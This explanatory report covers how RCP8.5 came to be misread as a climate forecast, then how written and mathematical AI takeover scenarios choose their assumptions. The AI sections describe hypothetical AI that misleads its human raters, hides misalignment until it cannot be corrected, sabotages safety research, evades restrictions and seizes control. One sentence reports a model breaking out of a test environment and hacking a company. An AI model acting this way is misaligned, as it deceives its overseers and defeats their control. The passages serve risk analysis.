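Energy modellers used "business as usual" as a technical term for a scenario without new climate policy. The team that built RCP8.5 called it a business-as-usual case in 2011, and in that sense they were right. Dozens of other scenarios also qualified, and Hausfather and colleagues point out that some of them had total emissions as low as RCP4.5's. Outside the field, however, the phrase suggests what will happen if people carry on as they are, so a scenario that only assumed no new climate policy came to be read as a forecast.

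The selection of pathways made this misunderstanding more likely. In the other three RCPs, forcing either levelled off or peaked and declined, so RCP8.5 was the only one that represented a world without climate policy. Climate scientists who wanted to show what policy could achieve had no other pathway to use for comparison. The planners had also arranged for climate modellers to receive the concentrations first, while energy modellers developed new social and economic stories in parallel. This saved years, but it let many researchers use RCP8.5 without needing to know its assumptions about coal or a population of 12 billion. RealClimate calls the reasons behind a pathway "a secondary concern" for climate modellers.

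By 2016 the designers had good evidence that 8.5 was an unusual outcome even without climate policy. The new set drew on five stories of how society might develop, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). Only the fifth, in which the world grows rich quickly on fossil fuels, produced enough emissions to reach 8.5. The middle-of-the-road story came out closer to 7.0, so O'Neill and colleagues added a pathway at that level to give impact researchers another no-policy case. They still told groups running fewer than four pathways to put SSP5-8.5 first. SSP5-8.5 and RCP8.5 could not both be business as usual, because they reached the same forcing through almost opposite futures. SSP5-8.5 assumed rapid growth and heavy investment in education, whereas RCP8.5 assumed slow growth and a crowded, unequal world.

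An anonymous referee complained that the design gave too little weight to the Paris Agreement, under which governments had promised to hold warming well below 2°C, and implied that business as usual was the most likely future. In their *Response to Review Comments*, O'Neill and colleagues replied that they made no judgement about which pathways were feasible in the real world and required only that an integrated assessment model could produce each one. That standard is reasonable for an experiment but much weaker than most readers would expect for a future that governments were preparing for.

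Impact studies then attached dates and costs to the pathway. The US government's 2018 National Climate Assessment estimated that under RCP8.5 lost labour would cost the country $155 billion a year by 2090, about half of it avoidable under RCP4.5. Journalists often dropped the pathway's name. In 2017 David Wallace-Wells wrote in *The Uninhabitable Earth*, a widely read New York magazine article, that the IPCC projected about four degrees of warming by the start of the next century if the world stayed on its present course. The figure came from RCP8.5, but describing it as the result of the present course made it a forecast. Two years later he told readers that this future now looked much less likely.

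Hausfather and colleagues blame the change partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who develop scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. RealClimate concedes that banks and consultants have treated the newer pathways as predictions, and that adaptation planners have often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely.

### Was RCP8.5 ever plausible?

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. The answer depends largely on whether "recoverable" means reserves or resources. Reserves are known deposits that companies can extract profitably with today's prices and technology, while resources also include deposits that are undiscovered or too expensive to extract. Burning more than the known reserves is physically possible, but it would require prices or technology to change in coal's favour for decades.

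Hausfather and Peters (2020) argued in *Nature* that RCP8.5 was becoming less likely each year because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had stopped growing. They urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. In 2019, Hausfather and Ritchie had proposed about 3°C of warming, rather than 4°C or 5°C, as the new business as usual.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy made the main defence in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that total emissions between 2005 and 2020 were within about 1% of RCP8.5, and argued that the scenario was also the best match to mid-century under existing and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that fossil fuel emissions were already below RCP8.5, and that the close match depended on high estimates of emissions from land use, such as clearing forests.

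The agreement up to 2020 is weak evidence about which pathway the world will follow to 2100, because the four pathways differed little in their early years. The defence works better for studies that stop around 2050. By 2100, annual emissions under SSP5-8.5 are about 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly four times those under the pathway that now represents current policies.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. has been the most persistent critic of how researchers used RCP8.5. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), he and Ritchie argued that scientists kept using outdated scenarios long after the problems were clear, which they called a serious failure of scientific integrity. In their view, this undermined the many studies that treated RCP8.5 as the world's expected future, and the assessments that relied on those studies.

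RealClimate answers that the objections came years after the models had finished running. That is true of much of the recent criticism, but Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published theirs in 2017, and O'Neill and colleagues had scheduled the SSP5-8.5 runs for 2017 and 2018. RealClimate is more persuasive about how researchers used the results, and notes that even the harshest critics accept uses such as detecting a signal. Pielke's complaint is stronger against studies that presented RCP8.5 results as the expected future than against those that only needed a large signal.

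Hausfather, Peters and Forster agree with Pielke that RCP8.5 was never likely, and concede that a tripling of emissions may not have been especially plausible even in 2011. But they dispute his claim that its retirement has nothing to do with progress. Baseline scenarios from the late 2010s averaged about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, while the draft of the new current-policy pathway gave 2.8°C. They credit policy and technology with this reduction of about 0.7°C, rather than the full 1.7°C between RCP8.5 and the new pathway. They admit that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. But Climate Action Tracker, which follows national policies, lowered its projection from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026, which also suggests that the improvement is real.

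### The 2026 redesign

The new pathways are for the next IPCC assessment. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Its replacement, called High, is meant to have emissions "as high as plausible". High assumes that governments abandon climate policies, countries compete instead of cooperating, and clean energy stops getting cheaper.

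The team released the emissions data for all seven pathways on 1 September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran old and new pathways through the same simple climate model:

| Pathway | CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Total CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Central estimate of warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 126 | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
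| Medium | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| High-to-low | −1 | 2,566 | 2.8°C |
| Medium-low | −9 | 1,757 | 2.3°C |
| Low | −9 | 673 | 1.8°C |
| Low-to-negative | −25 | 384 | 1.7°C |
| Very low | −6 | 310 | 1.6°C |

Negative numbers mean people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. The highest pathways of the three previous generations all reached between 4.6°C and 4.9°C, so this is the first time the top of the range has come down. The bottom has risen slightly, because emissions did not start falling in 2020 as the old lowest pathway required.

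Van Vuuren and colleagues tried to prevent the old misunderstanding. They named the pathways after their emission levels and wrote that High is not a "business-as-usual" scenario. They also dropped scenarios without any climate policy, and the pathways now start from the policies in place in 2025. Medium keeps those policies for the rest of the century, but the team warns against treating it as the most likely outcome. Some readers will probably still take it for a forecast, because it continues current policies and its name suggests a middle estimate, even though it has the second-highest emissions of the new pathways.

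High is an imperfect bounding case. The team judged it plausible assuming that climate change does not damage the economy or society. They left damage out so that impact researchers would not count it twice, but the omission matters most for High, where the damage would be greatest. In High, the world also burns considerably more fossil fuel than all known reserves, though much less than the estimated resources, so Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's objection to RCP8.5 applies in a milder form.

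### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

Van Vuuren and colleagues declined to say how probable any of the pathways is. They note that other researchers have assigned probabilities to future emissions, but only by making subjective judgements that many in the field don't share. They do expect the highest and lowest pathways to be less likely than those in between.

Climate researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about whether emissions scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published a set of 40 scenarios and declined to rank them by likelihood. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001) that policymakers can't judge a risk without some idea of its probability, and that if experts don't provide one, users will make up their own with less knowledge. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped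 to write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that probabilities in natural science come from repeated measurements, and nobody can repeat the history of a society. They argued that asking experts for numbers would only hide how little anyone knew.

Planners need probabilities to decide what is worth building. Suppose raising a sea wall costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of damage if the world followed High, but none otherwise. Raising the wall is worth the cost if the chance of High is above 5%. Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", which could mean 2% or 20%, so a planner who knows only that High is plausible can't tell whether to raise the wall.

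Counting scenarios does not show how likely an outcome is. In the previous round, two of the five main pathways exceeded 3.5°C of warming by 2100 on the central estimate, and none of the seven new ones do. Treating the pathways in each set as equally likely would imply that the risk of exceeding 3.5°C had fallen from 40% to zero, but much of that change comes from which pathways the designers chose to include.

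The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider on the main point. The planners withheld probabilities and warned readers not to infer any, yet many users treated the highest pathway as the most likely. But Grübler and Nakicenovic had reason to distrust expert numbers. If the planners had asked experts for probabilities when emissions were rising fast, the experts might well have overestimated the chance of a coal-heavy century, and an official number would have been harder to correct than a misleading label. Emissions also depend on political choices, including some that people make after seeing the scenarios.

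Calling SSP5-8.5 implausible is already a vague judgement about probability. The team could make such judgements more useful without pretending to be precise, for example by giving a wide range for the chance that emissions exceed those in the High scenario and stating which policies the range assumes. It leaves these estimates to other researchers.

### What this meant for policy

Whether a study or rule based on RCP8.5 needs changing depends on what people use it for. In England, the Environment Agency draws on RCP8.5 for the sea level rise that developers must allow for when assessing flood risk. This can be sound, because a wall that withstands a large rise will also withstand a smaller one. But some people will build more protection than they need, which may be acceptable for a power station but not for a car park.

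RCP8.5 is much less suitable for estimating what a new climate policy would achieve. According to Hausfather, the new Medium pathway has roughly the same emissions as the old 4.5 pathway. A government that counted the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 as the benefit of a new policy would therefore take credit for avoiding a future the world is no longer heading for.

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that criticised federal agencies for using RCP8.5, calling it a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions, such as burning more coal than the world can recover. The order directs agencies to be open about how likely their scenarios are, and to rely on highly unlikely ones only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise relevant to the decision. Many scientists objected because the order gives political appointees power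 over what counts as sound science.

The demand for openness about likelihood is reasonable, and Schneider wanted much the same. But an agency that uses High has no official probability to report, because the designers didn't provide one. An official could also call High very unlikely because it assumes that people will burn more fossil fuel than the known reserves contain, although the designers consider it plausible. If agencies became reluctant to use unlikely scenarios, they would lose a good way to test whether a dam or power station could survive a bad outcome.

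On 17 May 2026 President Trump responded to the new design on social media. According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, he wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE" and claimed that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had made no such admission, and the 2007 report had said from the start that RCP8.5 was not a forecast. RCP8.5 studies can still be right about the effects of very high emissions even if emissions turn out lower. The criticism does apply to people who told the public that the world was heading for RCP8.5, because that was a forecast and it now looks wrong.

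Hausfather and colleagues replied that the administration was itself rolling back climate policy and restricting clean energy, the developments that High describes. They also rejected the idea that the worst projected impacts are no longer possible. Warming could still be that severe with lower emissions, because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond or how much carbon dioxide forests and oceans will keep absorbing. In Hausfather's analysis, the central 90% of results for High runs from 2.6°C to 4.4°C by 2100, so its upper end is well above the lower end for RCP8.5, 3.7°C. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a short statement from the energy modellers' consortium, also says that warming could still pass 4°C this century.

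The chances increase after 2100, because warming continues as long as people emit more carbon dioxide than they remove. Under Medium, the chance of exceeding 4°C is about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150. Under High, it reaches about 60% by 2150, with roughly a 20% chance of exceeding 5°C. These figures assume the world follows the given pathway, and there is no agreed estimate of how likely either pathway is.

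## Which assumptions do written scenarios of AI takeover make, and why?

Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so anyone who writes about one has to assume who builds the AI, how they train it, how quickly it improves and how governments respond. Some of these assumptions are the writer's best guesses. Others make the story easier to follow or supply a specific detail it needs. The best-known scenarios since 2022 combine both kinds, and readers have often mistaken the second kind for forecasts.

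### Cotra's three assumptions

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. It describes an imaginary company, Magma, and makes three assumptions. "Racing forward" means companies try to train the most powerful AI they can, as fast as they can. "HFDT scales far" means one training method, human feedback on diverse tasks, is enough to produce transformative AI. "Naive safety effort" means companies take ordinary precautions, such as correcting bad behaviour when they notice it, but do nothing designed specifically to prevent a takeover.

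Human feedback on diverse tasks is a training method in which people rate an AI's work on many kinds of problem, and the system is adjusted to earn higher ratings. But raters make mistakes, so a system will sometimes score higher by misleading them than by being honest. Cotra argued that a very capable system trained this way would learn to do whatever earns high ratings. It would behave well while people could still correct it, but once they couldn't, it might achieve more of its goals by taking control.

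The assumption about safety serves the same purpose as leaving climate policy out of a baseline emissions scenario. It shows what the method would lead to by itself, so people can see what they need to prevent. Cotra put the condition in her title, which begins "Without specific countermeasures". A reader who accepts her whole argument still needs a separate estimate of how likely companies are to take those countermeasures.

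### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, built on her analysis later that year. He had found it hard to recommend any action, because many that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. He therefore turned to nearcasting, which means planning as if transformative AI arrived in a world much like today's.

Karnofsky kept Magma and its training method. He stipulated that Magma's leaders had good reason to expect transformative AI within about a year, and that they could hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a competitor releasing a similar one. AI would still learn by trial and error, and people would know little about what went on inside it. It would have many new commercial uses, but it would not yet have automated science or caused explosive economic growth.

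Cotra assumes that AI companies are racing and take few precautions, so her scenario shows what could happen if nobody tries very hard to prevent a takeover. Karnofsky instead gives his company 6 to 24 months, which lets him ask how it should use that time.

He gave several reasons for staying close to the present. Once analysts know what would be best in today's world, they can ask which expected changes would alter the answer. People would also have the least time to react if AI came early, which is part of the leverage argument for short timelines. If analysts repeated the exercise every few years, they could see how their advice changed, a weak form of feedback in a field that has almost none. And a few major decisions are easier to picture than hundreds of small ones.

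Karnofsky admitted that his assumptions did not fit together very naturally. If transformative AI is a year away and the world has hardly changed, the transition must be extremely fast. He expected a faster transition than most people imagine, but not that fast, and called this a key way reality would probably differ from his scenario. Advice that depends on the speed, such as not counting on small accidents to warn people in time, therefore needs checking against a slower transition. The speed matters less for advice about how to catch an AI that misleads its raters.

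### What happens in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen were the main authors, Romeo Dean worked on the computing forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that many people had talked about AI takeover without working through what it would look like. A detailed story gives readers something specific to dispute, and more people will finish it than would finish an abstract argument.

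The story is about OpenBrain, a fictional American company with the world's best AI. By early 2026, AI makes the company's progress in AI software 50% faster. In early 2027, when OpenBrain has nearly automated coding, China steals OpenBrain's best model and is soon only a few months behind. AI systems then take over the research that produces their successors. Within about a year, OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

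Meanwhile, the systems become misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and someone who has resigned leaks a memo about it to The New York Times. A committee of officials and company managers then votes on whether to slow down.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AI builds successors that share its goals, and people put these systems in charge of more and more of the government, the army of new robots and the factories that make them. The United States and China agree to end their rivalry, but both countries' AI systems are misaligned, and the agreement only unites those systems. By 2030 people have no real control, and the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, which works, although nobody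 has time to confirm this.

### Which parts the authors believed

Lifland and his co-authors wanted their scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Lifland says they chose roughly what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as when AI would automate nearly all work, whether it would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved. They then had to invent many details they knew were improbable.

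AI 2027 lists several hypotheses about the AI's goals and bases its story on the favoured one, in which the AI comes to value for its own sake whatever is useful for almost any purpose, such as resources and influence. Eli Lifland, a co-author, recalls giving this hypothesis a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%". By that estimate, it is at least 80% likely to be wrong, even if it is the most likely of the hypotheses.

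The low probability of this particular goal hardly weakens the story if many other goals would lead to the same ending. The authors think that once everyone relies on misaligned AI, many different goals and weapons would lead to human extinction. But if many of the other possible goals would leave an AI content to work alongside people, the ending depends on a detail that the authors thought unlikely.

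Choosing the most likely event at every step also leaves a scenario with too few surprises. If something very surprising has a 3% chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one surprise over five years is about 84%, but a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises for this reason. But each surprise the authors added would have looked far-fetched by itself and been easy for critics to attack. On Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo describes the scenario as the team's best guess, at each moment, of what would most likely happen next. Following that method strictly would produce a story much calmer than the future the authors expected.

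### Why there are two endings

AI 2027 has a slowdown ending as well as a race ending. Its authors thought the race ending more likely, so a pure forecast could have stopped there. Lifland gives two main reasons for adding the slowdown. The team wanted to show what success would look like and which decisions would lead to it, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident.

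They had hoped to write a safer success story, in which the world would survive even if making AI safe took longer than a few months. They tried for some time but could not find political events that seemed realistic and gave people enough time. In the published version, humanity is luckier at several points than they would expect.

Lifland considers this failure a useful result because it shows how much international politics would have to change if making AI safe takes years. The failure is fairly weak evidence that no such path exists, since the authors may not have thought of one. A year later, much the same team published a scenario in which the world gains a decade. They did this by relaxing the requirement in *AI 2027* that governments do what the authors expect.

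### Why the date stayed at 2027

When work on the first draft began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. By AGI he means roughly AI that is at least as good as top experts at almost every cognitive task. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The story kept its date partly because changing it would have taken so much work. Lifland says the team could adjust the computing figures late in the project, but delaying the whole story by a year or two would have meant rewriting a large part of it. The team also still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, so they could defend it as close to the mode.

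AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists the two men's medians for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The team published this history because several newspapers had got it wrong. The Guardian, The Independent and others correctly reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction, but they compared the year in the story, which was a mode, with new medians or with results from the team's new numerical model. Going from 2027 to the end of 2030 looks like a delay of about three and a half years, but his median moved by about two and a half years and his mode by only about one, to 2028 as of early 2026. Some reporters also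 attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the default settings were Lifland's, and some implied that the team had been confident about 2027.

The authors accepted part of the blame because they had not presented their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

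Their forecasts soon moved earlier again. In August, after the April update, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his median was back to about 2028, where it had been when *AI 2027* came out. The January headlines were therefore out of date. He thought the change would probably come after the end of 2027 but by 2030.

### Is the date misleading?

Critics of *AI 2027* often say that people remember the year but not the uncertainty about it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the project paid to criticise its next scenario, thinks the title is catchy at the expense of the message. He advised the team to leave most dates out of the next scenario, because the pace would depend on things nobody can predict, such as progress in safety research and what voters want.

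In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz replies that nobody can tell such a story properly without dates, and that critics would have mocked the authors for leaving them out. He adds that people who read only the headline were never going to engage with the content.

Mowshowitz is right about the story itself, because available computing power, how far China lags and the politics of an election year all depend on the calendar. His argument is weaker for the title, since a story can contain dates without being named after one. The people who misread the date included journalists writing articles about the forecast, not just casual readers. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, so it matters what busy officials take from it.

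The authors have since partly remedied this by giving each scenario a different date. In their second scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. That year is Larsen's median estimate, though Kokotajlo considers it rather late.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The team published its second scenario in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the announcement, explains that Plan A is "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the authors think it plausible enough to aim for. Little changes until 2028, when AI becomes the main issue in the American presidential election. The next president then has five options:

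| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence as fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months, but stays ahead of China |
| B | Slows down and also tries to hold China back, for example by sabotage |
| A | Agrees with China on slower, open development that both can verify |
| S | Agrees with China to shut AI development down |

In the main story, the president chooses Plan A. The two countries pause AI development for about six months in 2029 while they set up inspections. From then on, companies have to publish what they do in the data centres where they train AI, and both governments can destroy any data centre built after the deal. In the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts, the countries stop making it more capable and put huge numbers of these systems to work on safety. They build superintelligence in 2040.

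The "slowdown" is not expected to feel slow. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the scenario's economy roughly doubles every year, and that only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37.

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures give a 4–17% chance that the world follows something like the plan and avoids catastrophe. In July, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Lawfare's host noted that Kokotajlo had since raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%.

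### What an unlikely success story can teach

Kokotajlo recommends testing plans by writing such stories, a method he calls scenario scrutiny. Many plans sound good in outline but prove unworkable when someone describes, year by year, how people would carry them out. A plan that passes this test might still fail in practice, but its author will have found some of the problems.

Plan A assumes that the deal with China begins in 2029, yet Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in July. By his own estimate, the deal had about an even chance of coming too late to prevent what it was designed to prevent. He now wishes the story had started with American regulation, which the United States could begin sooner. He also thinks China would take an offer more seriously from a government that had already restrained its own companies.

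Working through the details can also show why a plan needs a particular feature, and it gives critics specific numbers to dispute. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) explains why the slowdown can't last forever. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the world's AI chips, and that a government secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The deal must therefore achieve its purpose within a decade or two. If inspectors could find only 90% of the chips, the deadline would be much shorter.

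The team also played out alternatives as games. Kokotajlo recalls that in about two of them, governments limited computing power without being able to see what companies used it for. Safety research made little progress in several years, a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game the AI was safe, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. The games gave the team reasons to insist on openness and on spreading AI among many companies and countries, though a few games can't show how often such outcomes would happen.

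A detailed plan lets critics accept some parts and reject others. *plan a by ai 2040*, a sympathetic review, endorses most of the plan's advice but suggests leaving a limit on the number of robots out of the main agreement, because that limit would be the hardest to negotiate. The reviewer gives about a 70% chance that the plan would leave the world with many roughly equal AI systems, as its authors expect, and about a 70% chance that reliable lie detection would arrive in time. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of both is about 49%.

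Alexander also suggests using Plan A as a "floor" for judging other proposals. If a politician wants to ban data centres or abolish safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where that would lead and whether the result would be better than Plan A. This works even if Plan A is unlikely, provided people remember that the rival proposal may be much easier to carry out. An ambitious plan with a 10% chance of adoption can be worth less than a modest one with a 60% chance.

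### Objections to Plan A

In Alexander's description, the United States is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave believably and try to thwart it when they have a reason to. This is an extreme assumption in the plan's favor, like the assumption in JANUS that weapons always worked as advertised. The plan's success with an unusually wise American government does not show that it would work with an ordinary one, though failure even under those conditions would have shown that the plan was poor.

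Ngo's main complaint is that readers can't tell what the team wants from what it expects. Kokotajlo partly agrees and says the team could have been clearer. He says the story consists of the main recommendations and predictions of what would follow from them, and a supplement lists which is which. But some parts mix the two. In the story, the American government pays its citizens a share of the wealth from AI and gives people abroad a smaller share. The team recommends paying both groups and would like foreigners to get more, but it used the lower figure because it thought that was realistic.

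The year in the title has the same problem. Ngo asks whether 2040 is the best date for handing power to AI, the most realistic of the good dates or the easiest to sell. Alexander explains that once people have entrusted the most dangerous decisions to safe AI, there is no hurry to build superintelligence, and if the AI advises waiting until 2100, people should wait. In the story, superintelligence follows soon after the handover only for "narrative flow". So the 2040 in the title is partly a storytelling device, whereas the 2027 in the earlier title was close to a forecast, and the titles don't show this difference.

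Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first thought that Plan A needed too many improbable things to go right. He then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and that the plan was the best available. Mowshowitz answers the objection by noting that unlikely things happen all the time, and that a scenario without any would be even less likely.

Kokotajlo's answer works for incidental details, such as who wins the election, because the plan could succeed with a different winner, but it doesn't work for events the plan requires. He names three that seem unlikely to him: a major deal with China, a significant slowdown by the companies, and complete openness about research. If each had the same probability given the ones before it, that probability would need to be 37–58% for the whole plan to have a 5–20% chance, which is high for events he calls unlikely. The estimates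 may still be consistent, because a government determined enough to make the deal would probably also slow its companies down, and because "something like" Plan A could include versions with less openness.

Ngo also thinks the rivalry between the United States and China is too fixed in the scenario. He expects AI to disrupt politics inside both countries, which could make their leaders cautious even without a treaty. Mowshowitz replies that people in Washington would dismiss a scenario that ignored the distrust between the two governments. Kokotajlo has said that Ngo may be right, but that the recommendations make sense even to someone who believes in the race.

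All of this assumes that superintelligence is possible and fairly close. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to start, and Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who shares this view should oppose Plan A. Andy Masley, an early reviewer, said he had no idea whether the scenario's assumptions about rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI safe or AI's ability to replace human workers were right, but that it was surprisingly hard to find holes in what followed from them. Lee and Masley could both be right, because Lee was judging the scenario as a forecast, while Masley was judging only whether its conclusions followed from its assumptions.

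The most practical objection to a slowdown deal is that a failed attempt could leave the world worse off. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the computing power that would build up during a slowdown "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it about ten times as fast. If the deal collapsed after computing power had grown a hundredfold, a transition to superintelligence that would once have taken a year could take about five weeks.

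In response, the plan proposes that both governments be able to destroy the new data centres. In case the switches fail, it also proposes that the United States build its data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. The sympathetic review adds that researchers would have learned more about safety by then, which might matter more than the speed. These are reasonable answers, but they rely on the governments carrying out one of the stranger parts of the plan during a crisis. A country that adopted the slowdown without the safeguards would take the risk that Davidson describes.

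### One story or several?

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios for advanced AI with ten endings in total. Its staff began with a systematic method for choosing the scenarios and then revised their drafts with an independent group of AI experts. They also sought informal comments from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

Writing several scenarios makes it harder to mistake any one of them for the forecast, but even a set covers only a small share of what could happen. If the future depended on just ten yes-or-no questions, there would be 1,024 combinations of answers, and ten endings would cover less than 1% of them. A set is useful because readers can compare its scenarios. If two endings branch from the same beginning, a reader can see what the decision at the fork changes. A policy that helps in most of the endings also depends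 less on any one assumption than a policy that helps in only one.

Each scenario in a set usually has less detail than a single scenario would, because ten endings have to share the same pages and effort. Only working out dates and quantities revealed Plan A's late start and the importance of the last 1.5% of chips. Readers of a set may also choose the scenario that suits their existing views, or count the endings as if they were equally likely. A policy that works in eight of ten endings does not therefore have an 80% chance of working, just as Taiwan's survival in most of the CSIS games does not give its chance of surviving a real invasion.

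The Centre's staff consulted the people behind *AI 2027*, so any agreement between the Centre's work and that scenario is not fully independent evidence. Kokotajlo would like more groups to write scenarios, and welcomed *Europe 2031* although he disagrees with parts of it. When different groups write scenarios, people can argue about which is more realistic, and the scenarios are less likely to share blind spots than five from one team.

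Plan A compromises by giving a long scenario for the plan it recommends and short ones for the other four. Kokotajlo has also given probabilities for at least two of the five, so readers can see that he considered Plan A, at 18%, slightly less likely than the race in Plan D, at 20%, even though Plan A got most of the pages.

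## How do simplifying assumptions drive the results of mathematical AI models?

Mathematical models contain far fewer assumptions than written scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which contain hundreds, so anyone can change one assumption and work out the new result. Nobody can rerun a written scenario this way. In the best-known models of AI development, changing one assumption can turn a fairly safe race into a dangerous one or move a forecast by several years.

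### Wrong about the world but right for the argument

An inaccurate model can still be good enough to test a particular argument. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson) illustrates this with a rocket. Alice points her rocket straight at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob thinks it will miss, because the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. They can test Bob's argument without predicting the flight accurately, but their model has to include the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement and the length of the journey.

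Very rough figures are then enough. The Moon travels about one kilometre a second, so during a three-day flight it moves some 260,000 kilometres, or about 75 times its own width. This ignores gravity and the curve of the Moon's orbit, but it shows that Bob has a point. A model that described the rocket's engines in detail but kept the Moon still would not help. The Cold War first-strike calculation had the same weakness, because it left out the submarines.

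Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a model would need in order to test an argument that AI could cause human extinction. The argument concerns the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. Each step of the argument puts a condition on the model:

| Step in the argument | What the model must include | Example that fails |
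|---|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Values such as happiness are not basic building blocks | An AI with two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
| A slightly wrong goal gives the AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings | Almost anything can be changed or dismantled | A virtual conference hall full of inert furniture |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcome represents human extinction | A racing game in which a boat can crash |
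| A powerful AI can get around restrictions | The AI can influence others, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions or do something its designers did not foresee | A model of Earth built in the game Minecraft |

The modeller must also have tried to make the model match reality. Chess, for example, is a poor model of a war between medieval kingdoms. Finally, a proof requires a model that a team of outstanding experts could solve by finding strategies for the AI and showing that they are nearly the best possible.

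This last condition conflicts with the others, because each condition from the table makes a model larger and so harder to solve. A world with just 100 parts that an AI can dismantle or leave alone has about 10³⁰ possible states, before the modeller adds people who react to what the AI does. Nobody can solve the real world, which meets all the other conditions. Some forms of poker are solvable, but nothing in them represents people or their extinction. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, since the obvious alternative to theory is to build increasingly powerful AI and see what happens.

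They have not proved that every model meeting the conditions is too complex, and experts can solve more complex models as their tools improve. They also allow that people might divide the problem into smaller parts and study each with a simpler model, as most modellers already do. For example, a model of a race between AI developers can assume some chance of disaster. Such a model can show how competition affects the precautions that developers take, but not whether AI is dangerous.

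### Racing to the precipice

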